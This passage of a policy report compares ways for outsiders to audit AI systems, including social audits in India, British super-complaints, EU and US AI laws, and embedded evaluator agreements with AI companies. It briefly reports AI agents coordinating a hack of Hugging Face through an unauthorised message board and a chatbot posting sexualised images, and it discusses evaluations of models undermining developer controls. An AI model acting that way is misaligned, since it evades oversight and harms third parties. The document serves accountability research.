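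A new law replaced the scheme on 1 July 2026. Section 20 of the law, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (India Code, 2025), keeps the village assembly's social audits and its right to see wage lists, bills, digital records and geo-tagged photographs. The central government decides how the audits work. The Ministry of Rural Development's draft *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026 related to VB G RAM G Act* (2026) would require an audit of every village council at least once every six months, with records handed over 15 days beforehand. The state's senior government auditor would chair the independent audit unit's board, which would also have five members from civil society, universities or training institutes. The head of the rural development department could sit on the board but not chair it.

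The draft also addresses the weak follow-up by setting deadlines. A local officer would have 30 days to report how they had acted on the findings. If they missed that deadline, the case would pass automatically to the district coordinator, who would have another 30 days. Officials would have to recover stolen money within five months of the village meeting. These deadlines are sensible, but their effect will depend on whether anyone punishes officials who ignore them. In Andhra Pradesh, the hearings named those responsible, yet the state recovered little of the money.

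Much of this would suit the council's benefits chatbot. Tenants could compare their own conversations with the council's logs, and a benefits adviser and a programmer could check what tenants can't. The council and the software firm could then answer the findings at a public meeting. The law would have to name the records, such as the chatbot's instructions, its update history and the contract. India may soon need such a list too, because the new law's preamble promises AI for planning, audits and reducing fraud risk, but Section 20 doesn't expressly mention that software's rules or error rates.

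The public hearing is a poor fit for ChatGPT because its users have no common meeting place and no official they can summon. Villagers also had an obvious claim to the scheme's accounts because it spent public money, while a private company's customers have no such claim unless a law creates it.

### Government audits and village monitoring in Indonesia

An earlier experiment in Indonesia assigned audits at random, which Andhra Pradesh did not do. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages learned before construction that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Separately, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending, and some of those villages also received anonymous comment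 forms.

To measure theft, Olken compared what each village reported spending on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost. For the estimate, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to work out how much material had gone into them, and surveyors asked about prices and wages. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

Government audits cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms had a statistically significant effect on total missing spending. The audits helped, but almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages, and project officials there gave more jobs to relatives.

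Some successes don't show up in the average. Invitations reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, which made up three quarters of the cost. Comment forms reduced missing spending in some cases, but only when schools handed them out. Otherwise, the village elite could pass them to their own supporters.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper, reanalyse Olken's data and reach a more favourable view of the villagers. They combine the two kinds of invitation and look separately at villages with and without a government audit. These are the shares of spending that went missing:

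| | No invitations | Invitations through schools |
|---|---|---|
| No government audit | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Government audit | 19.2% | 20.1% |

Invitations sent through schools worked nearly as well as a government audit when there was no audit, but added nothing when there was one. Gonzalez and colleagues found that people in audited villages attended and spoke up less, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with any problem. This is plausible, but the groups are small and the researchers chose the comparison long after the experiment. Invitations sent through neighbourhood heads had hardly any effect, with or without an audit.

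Even on this reading, the villagers had advantages that AI users lack. They could see the road, and the project received its second and third payments only after a village meeting had approved the accounts. A tenant can't see that a chatbot has quoted last year's rate, and tenants have no say over whether the council pays the software firm. User complaints are therefore good for finding faults the victim notices, like missing wages, but not faults like missing gravel. Finding those requires somebody to run tests and inspect records, and somebody with power over the money has to act on the results. Development Pathways' *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection India Case Study* reaches a similar conclusion about Andhra Pradesh, where strong local elites could otherwise defeat civic campaigns.

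The experiment also suggests that the auditor should recruit volunteers through schools, libraries or advice centres, because if the council chooses which tenants test its chatbot, it may pick the satisfied ones.

### Super-complaints in Britain

In Britain, some consumer groups can require the competition regulator to respond to their complaints. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the government designates groups, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, that may send the regulator a "super-complaint" about any feature of a market that significantly harms consumers. The regulator must publish within 90 days what it will do, if anything, and why. The groups choose the subject and collect the evidence themselves, without special access to companies' records.

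In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies in five markets, including insurance and broadband, charged loyal customers about £4 billion a year more than new ones. The regulator that received the complaint replied three months later and largely agreed. From January 2022, more than three years after the complaint, the financial regulator banned insurers from charging existing home and motor customers more than new ones for the same policy.

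A regulator may also reject a request. In 2016 Which? asked the payments regulator to make banks do more for customers whom fraudsters had tricked into transferring money. The regulator declined to make banks liable, and refunds became compulsory only in October 2024. But a published refusal gives campaigners reasons they can test and rebut. Without a deadline, a response can take years. The first super-complaint about policing was made in December 2018, under a separate scheme with no fixed date for the final report, and the official response came two years later.

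The Online Safety Act 2023 extends the idea to social media and search services. Since the end of 2025, groups have been able to complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which first decides whether the group is eligible and then has 90 days to respond. An eligible group must have relevant expertise and be independent of the companies the Act regulates. The complaint must concern significant harm to users or the public, or to their freedom of expression.

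Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single service or company only if it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. This is awkward for field auditors, because an audit is most useful when it names one product. An auditor of ChatGPT could probably meet the condition because ChatGPT has so many users, but an auditor of a smaller companion chatbot would do better to test several and complain about a fault they share. The benefits chatbot is outside the scheme because a tool that searches only one website doesn't count as a search engine under the Act.

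The duty to reply is the easiest feature of these four models to apply to AI, because it doesn't require the government to open anyone's records and the auditor pays for most of the evidence. But a complaint about an AI system's wrong answer on benefits could fall to the council, an ombudsman, or the data protection or equality regulator, so a law would have to name one of them to receive complaints and pass them on to whoever must reply. Requiring groups to be designated could also exclude a new tenants' group with good evidence, so eligibility should depend on independence and sound methods rather than on size or age.

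### Visits to places of detention

Unlike super-complainants, who can't enter a company's premises, prison monitors can go inside prisons. The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, creates an international subcommittee and requires each member state to have a national body that regularly visits places of detention. More than 90 states have joined. The national bodies choose which places to visit and whom to interview, speak to detainees in private, and see records of their treatment. The authorities must examine these bodies' recommendations and discuss how to carry them out, but don't have to accept them.

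Some countries give ordinary citizens or campaign groups a part in these inspections. In Britain, volunteers make unannounced visits to police cells, and in Slovenia the ombudsman takes non-profit groups along on inspections. The protocol doesn't expressly require national bodies to make unannounced visits, but the UN subcommittee's guidelines say they should be able to.

Evidence from health care mostly supports surprise visits. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. Other research found that unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, while announced ones could be better at revealing organisational problems. This is probably because notice gives managers time to have a ward cleaned, but also to assemble the staff and files needed for interviews.

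The Indonesian audits worked even though the villages knew they were coming. Officials can't easily put missing gravel back into a finished road, so knowing that an audit was certain gave them a reason not to steal it. A chatbot is more like the hospital ward, because its provider can change the answers within minutes and change them back after the test. An auditor can therefore test the chatbot unannounced, then arrange a visit to examine the logs and question the staff.

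The protocol's protection from reprisals is unusually broad. No authority may punish a person or organisation for giving information to the national body, whether the information is true or false. This protects a prisoner who misremembers a date, and stops officials from using a dispute over accuracy as an excuse for punishment. Uber drivers who share pay records, or council staff who report that a chatbot is failing, would benefit from the same rule. The rule should cover what they tell an auditor in confidence, but the auditor should remain responsible for checking a claim before publishing it.

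Even a treaty right of entry does not guarantee access. In October 2022 the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspended a visit to Australia after officials refused it access to several places of detention in New South Wales and Queensland. It later abandoned the visit, and had little means of pressure beyond publicity. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's 2016 comparison of 16 countries over 30 years found that independent monitoring helped reduce torture, but less than prosecuting torturers or providing safeguards such as prompt access to a lawyer.

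The case for free entry is weaker for AI companies than for prisons. Detainees can't leave, and the state that locks them up has no legitimate trade secrets about how it treats them. An AI company's offices hold customers' data and model weights that a thief could copy. It would be hard to justify giving a campaign group that is testing a shopping app the right to arrive unannounced and see everything. That right is much easier to justify at a welfare office that uses software to stop people's payments, because claimants can't go elsewhere and the office already has to account for its decisions.

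The UN subcommittee's confidentiality rule would also be a poor fit for field audits. Its reports on a country normally stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. Confidentiality can help monitors be let back in, but auditors who cannot order repairs or impose fines need to be able to publish their findings.

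## What AI law and company agreements already provide

A tenants' charity that finds a benefits chatbot misleading people needs four things from the law: a way to make an authority investigate, access to records, protection from lawsuits and account bans, and an answer by a set date. None of the laws and agreements in this table gives an outsider all four.

| | Can an outsider start an inquiry? | Information | Protection | Duty to answer |
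|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, yearly audits | No, the platform hires the auditor | A published report, without confidential parts | None | The platform must answer its own auditor within a month |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Users can, or a group acting for them | The status of the complaint | None | The regulator must assess the complaint, with no set date |
| EU AI Act, complaints | Anyone can | None | None | The authority must take the complaint into account |
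| EU code of practice | No, the company selects evaluators | Free access to released models | A promise not to retaliate against evaluators | None |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Anyone can complain | A summary of each audit | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can report a critical safety incident | Companies' published safety plans | Company staff only | None |
| Embedded assessments | No, the company chooses the assessor | Non-public models and records | Whatever the contract provides | None towards outsiders |

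Researchers who qualify under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act can also request data from the largest platforms.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, but lets them choose the audit firm. The Act excludes firms that recently sold related services to the platform, forbids fees that depend on the result, and makes the platform change firms after ten years. These rules still leave the firm with an incentive to please its client, which the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat removed.

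Paid auditors aren't always lenient, but a platform can get the same bad rating twice without changing its practice. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to check ages across its whole site. It argued that people would move to less safe sites and that checks could endanger adults' privacy, but the auditor rejected that reasoning.

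The platform must at least reply to the auditor's recommendations within a month of receiving them, either setting out how it will follow them or justifying its refusal. A campaign group that reported the same fault would have no right to such a reply.

X's risk assessment for 2026 acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. By then, outside counts had found that X's own chatbot had posted millions of sexualised images. Scott and Jahangir caution that this year's assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. An audit firm can learn far more about X's procedures than AI Forensics can, but someone still has to count the images the chatbot posts.

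OpenAI will have to commission the same kind of audit for ChatGPT. A campaign group has no right to take part, but it can send the audit firm its results and the ChatGPT answers it has saved before the firm writes its report. The group can also complain to a national regulator on behalf of users who authorise it to.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company or public body has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but it doesn't have to open an investigation, show the complainant any documents or reply by a set date.

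The complaint also has to identify a rule that somebody has broken, and the strictest rules, those for high-risk systems, don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

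Until then, the Act doesn't require providers to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, or build in human oversight. Nor does it require deployers to monitor these systems or keep their logs, or public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. Somebody who finds in early 2027 that a welfare-scoring system is biased will have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The Act's bans, including the new one on nudification apps, already apply.

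A city's benefits chatbot may not count as high-risk, because it answers questions and doesn't decide claims. A complaint about wrong answers would then have little basis in the Act, which mainly requires that users of such a chatbot be told it is a machine.

Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights have stronger powers. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems used in areas such as welfare or hiring. If that isn't enough to tell whether someone's rights have been breached, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Lighthouse Reports could test Amsterdam's fraud model only because the city agreed, whereas an equality body could insist on a test. These powers will be of little use before December 2027, since most of the documents don't have to exist until then.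 Field auditors can't use the powers directly and have to persuade one of these bodies to act.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

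Outsiders can reach these powers only indirectly. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can file a formal complaint with the Commission's AI Office. The software firm behind the benefits chatbot could therefore complain about the AI company, but the tenants' charity has no such right. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An auditor can send evidence to the panel but can't require it to issue an alert, and wrong housing rates in one city are very unlikely to count as an EU-level risk.

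The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and their access may include source code. This is the Act's most promising way for a non-profit with technical staff to take part, but the Commission decides whether to appoint experts and whom to choose.

### The code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers the most capable models, and its signatories promise outside evaluators more than the Act requires.

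After releasing a model, a company that signed must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not train on their tests without permission.

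The code also contains a safe harbour. The company may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication for more than 30 working days.

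These are good terms, and X's lawsuits show why a small group would want them. But the protection appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so a group that tests a model through a chat window without asking the company can't count on it. The chapter also concerns systemic risks, and the four it names for every model are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation could include large-scale political persuasion, but it wouldn't cover a test of benefit advice in Polish.

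### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require independent audits of AI systems in use. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated tools to screen job candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), written after interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an audit system that made hiring fairer. Its researchers could find only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit. For a companion study, *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits on 18.

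A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace a human decision, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that decides its recruiters give the tool's score little weight can conclude that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can check. Hired auditors often struggled to obtain data. The law requires employers to publish audit results, but not to stop using a tool that an audit found biased.

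Enforcement was weak too. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. Three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right office. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32.

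Auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute in interviews that the law did push some companies into wider checks on their AI. It also gave everyone the same test, which makes results easier to compare. The law gave civil-society groups no role in the audits, but the student search shows that they need only a web browser to check whether employers publish them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They also have to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they don't have to involve any.

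Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
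- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The definition is so narrow that OpenAI didn't have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as Goyal and colleagues point out. Members of the public, including auditors, can also report incidents to the state. But a chatbot's failure to alert the parent of a suicidal teenager is unlikely to fit any of the four descriptions.

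A more useful provision for auditors bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As with consumer law, an outside test could help the state's attorney general show that a statement was false. Only the attorney general can sue, and only over catastrophic risks.

Federal legislation on audits of the leading AI companies was still only a proposal in late November 2026, according to Goyal and colleagues. But companies promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

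### What the embedded assessors agreed to

The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little access a company could grant before these pledges. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days. The table compares the investigators' terms, in the first row, with three agreements from the autumn.

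| | Time and staff | What they examine | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Three people for six days | Seven agreed questions, without being able to query the main model | Any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Risks, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material in categories fixed beforehand, as judged by Anthropic |
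| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

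OpenAI also has an agreement with METR to look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and another with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks like contract work. That seems fair, because Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

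In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

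In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint about their manager. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

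Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Some check makes sense because one employee's remark may be wrong, but here the company being examined is the one that confirms it. Apollo is at least allowed to tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Funding is another weakness. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to test its models, though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better but doesn't yet exist. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence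 of embedded evaluators, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### When the evidence stays inside

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published the results on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the fixed categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

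The access was still valuable because it showed how close the estimated speed-up was to a factor of two, which nobody could have known from the public report alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up below two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

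Readers still have to take METR's word for much of this. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is legitimate, but Anthropic also decides which evidence would help them.

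Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do that.

### What each kind of auditor can see

Embedded assessors can examine unreleased models, the raw reasoning those models write before answering, and records of their training. They can therefore find a danger before release, which field auditors can't do.

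But they may never see what a deployer adds to the model, such as the search tool and instructions in the council's chatbot, and they won't meet the tenant who missed a deadline. A field auditor can test the finished chatbot without giving notice or agreeing the questions with anyone, and can publish every answer.

Each could explain results that the other can't. Testers found that ChatGPT's alerts didn't reach parents, but couldn't tell whether the system had failed to recognise the danger or had recognised it and failed to send the alert. Someone with OpenAI's logs could probably find out quickly. However, OpenAI's first four assessments concern models during training and internal use, and none covers parental alerts.

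## Designing a standing role for civil-society audits

Anyone can already question a council's benefits chatbot and publish the answers, and a law on field audits should preserve that freedom. Official status is useful only if it gives auditors things they can't get by themselves, such as access to a system's logs, protection from lawsuits or a reply by a set date. Lawmakers should first decide who qualifies, because the other decisions depend on it. For example, a regulator can't safely share other people's conversations with every tenants' group, though it can safely send any of them a reply.

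### Who qualifies

An open scheme excludes nobody, but the regulator must give a careless complaint the same attention as a careful audit. Registration requires groups to disclose their funding, methods and conflicts of interest, but does not assess their competence. Accreditation also assesses competence, which adds fees and delay.

In September 2026, California adopted a registration requirement for AI auditors, designed mainly for hired ones. From January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A test of a chatbot's answers probably falls outside that definition. A test of whether a legally required safeguard works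 comes closer, and a company could then try to discredit a damaging report because the people who wrote it weren't registered. Legislatures that copy the law should expressly exempt tests that the company did not commission.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a state licence. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did not improve quality. Raji and colleagues would open certification to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, because academics may choose questions for their novelty. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of accreditation, with the lowest covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics.

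It makes sense to require more of groups that are given more rights. Anyone could send in evidence, registered groups would be owed a reply, and only a group that had passed a check for a particular project would see confidential records. A small charity that only wants a reply would then avoid most of the paperwork.

Britain's criteria for online safety super-complaints show how hard the middle tier is to write. A group must be independent and expert, represent users or the public, and be likely to follow the regulator's guidance (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But platforms are allowed to fund the group and sit on its board, so a long-established body with industry money could qualify more easily than a new tenants' group with none. A proposed California measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), is more open. Its definition of a "qualified researcher" covers people at universities, non-profits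 and independent research bodies, and also allows people without such an affiliation to qualify.

### Access and protection

For a council chatbot, the instructions, update history, contract and search logs would usually be enough, provided the auditor picks the sample. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

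More sensitive material can stay with a public body. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private auditors under public oversight do most black-box testing. They also split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different people can do each job. A charity could write a test, have the regulator run it on the company's system, and judge the totals, much as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam's fraud model.

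The safe harbour described earlier should cover anyone who meets its conditions, registered or not. If it protected only recognised groups, companies could concentrate their lawsuits on the others. Recognised groups need extra rules because they may hold confidential material. Raji and colleagues would revoke the credentials of auditors who sell a company's information to competitors, use it for other purposes or neglect security. Manheim, Martin and colleagues add in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what an auditor may be unable to say.

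### Money and targets

The Gujarat trial is a good reason to pay auditors from a pool that the audited companies don't control. California chose differently in SB 813, a law signed on the same day as AB 1405. It creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company they assess may pay them, as long as the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. These terms rule out the crudest pressure on auditors, but a company can still look for a lenient one.

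A pool also has to cover computing, because a group that relies on free credits from AI companies can't easily investigate a company that withholds them. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI gave free. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

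Auditors should choose most of their own targets, because they hear complaints that the regulator may prefer not to hear. But people can't complain about a system if they don't know it scored them, so the fund could reserve a share, perhaps a fifth, for systems drawn at random from a public register. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends including affected communities in audits, and these communities could also nominate targets. Just Security proposes "user councils" as one of several counterweights to governments and companies, and such a council could nominate targets for audits of a service like ChatGPT.

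### What the regulator must do with a finding

Under the EU's AI Act, an authority only has to take a complaint into account, and it is hard to tell whether it has done so or ignored the complaint. At the other extreme, a law could require the regulator to enforce whatever a recognised auditor finds. That would give a campaign group the power to punish a company before anyone had weighed the company's defence.

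A published reply with reasons is a sensible middle course. It should state which findings the regulator accepts, what it will do and by when, and why it rejects the rest. For super-complaints, Ofcom must decide within 30 days whether a group is eligible and explain its decision, according to Hansard (2025). For groups that qualified in the past five years, the limit is 15 days. The 90-day limit for the main reply can be extended if Ofcom needs more information, according to Bristows' *Ofcom's new super-complaints regime under the Online Safety Act enters force*, so a new law should cap how long such requests can pause the deadline.

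### Who checks the auditors

Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board for AI, modelled on the board that the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of public companies. One study found that the US board's inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. An AI board would set rules on independence, decide what an audit should cover and discipline auditors. It could also keep a public register of audit reports, so that nobody could hide one.

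Manheim and colleagues want a standing board because fixed standards go out of date. They argue that a standard written for the first version of ChatGPT would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. Fixed limits also encourage companies to do just enough to pass. Manheim and colleagues favour general principles with some minimum rules. For a field audit, the principle "write down what counts as a failure before testing" will still apply after any update, while a required list of questions may end up in the next model's training data.

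Who sits on the board matters as much as its rules. Manheim and colleagues want a place for people whom AI has harmed, but they rely on the industry's cooperation and concede that a board wouldn't by itself prevent capture. Traditional audit firms are a danger as well as companies. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that these firms could impose their own standard methods and crowd out more ambitious research. California's law does little to prevent this. Its working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, while civil-society organisations appear only on a list of bodies that the state consults "as appropriate". A board for field audits should guarantee seats to field auditors and affected people, and companies and audit firms together should not hold a majority.

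The board could start with the interview questions, scoring rubric and report template in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues tried them on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Two trials and six expert interviews are thin evidence. The method also depends on cooperation from inside the audited organisation, so it would suit a visit to the council after an unannounced test.

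The board should check auditors' work as well as their credentials, by having someone rescore a random sample of saved answers. The American accounting board keeps some criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. That would be a bad rule here. Corrections should be public because readers may already have acted on a wrong failure rate.

### Three complete arrangements

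The decisions above can combine in many ways, but most proposals resemble one of these:

| | Duty to answer only | Recognised groups | Commissioned audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone with evidence that meets a basic test | Groups that accept published standards | Groups that a public body hires |
| Access | What any user can get | Named records, through the regulator | Whatever the public body can demand |
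| Who chooses the target | The auditor | The auditor | The public body |
| Money | The auditor's own | The auditor's own, plus grants | A pooled fund |
| Failure it prevents | A regulator silently ignoring good evidence | Lawsuits, and guesswork about causes | Neglect of systems that no campaign group follows |
| Failure it invites | A polite reply that changes nothing | Auditors who soften reports to keep their status | A government that spares its own systems |

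Super-complaints are the closest existing example of the first arrangement. It costs little, and the regulator can't punish critics by revoking their official status, because they have none. But the auditor may be able to show only that the chatbot fails in Polish, and the regulator can reply that the cause is unknown.

The second resembles Raji's 2021 proposal for certified auditors. Someone has to run the certification, and any test of competence will keep some people out.

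In the third, the public body can send auditors to places that complaints never come from. Stein and colleagues note that publicly appointed auditors could include civil-society groups. But a group that depends on such contracts for its income is no longer much of an outsider. The public body also needs staff who can judge the work. The paper estimates that a public body might need hundreds of employees for advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States.

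California's SB 813 doesn't fit any of the three. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework, and the law gives outsiders no right to records or replies. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of major developers of the most advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but that requirement wouldn't cover a council's chatbot.

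A country should probably begin with the duty to answer, which requires the least administration, and keep it open to everyone even after it adds recognition for groups that need access to records. Commissioned audits work best as a supplement, because if they replaced the other two, a single budget cut could end outside scrutiny.

### From 60 complaints to a reply

Suppose a country has adopted the second arrangement and named its local government ombudsman to receive findings about council software. A registered tenants' charity has 60 complaints about a council's benefits chatbot. Two advisers sort them and find 38 about wrong or incomplete answers on entitlements, 14 about refusals to answer, and 8 about slowness or tone. Tenants in rent arrears made 23 of the 38 complaints about entitlements, and nine of those tenants wrote in Polish.

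The charity decides to test answers about arrears in both languages. Under its plan, an error rate above 5% counts as a failure, a limit taken from the council's contract with the software firm. The 90-day deadline for the final reply follows the British model, and the other periods are invented.

| Day | Step | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The charity files its plan with the ombudsman, who keeps it from the council | Acknowledgement within 5 days |
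| 1–19 | It puts 200 questions to the chatbot in each language and scores the answers | None |
| 20 | It warns the council about the errors and asks for records | The council preserves its logs at once and hands over the records within 20 days |
| 22 | It publishes a short warning to tenants | None |
| 40 | The records arrive | None |
| 54 | It sends a draft report to the council and the software firm | 14 days to reply |
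| 75 | It publishes the report and files it | The ombudsman has 90 days |
| 165 | The ombudsman publishes a reasoned reply | If late, a parliamentary committee takes over the case |

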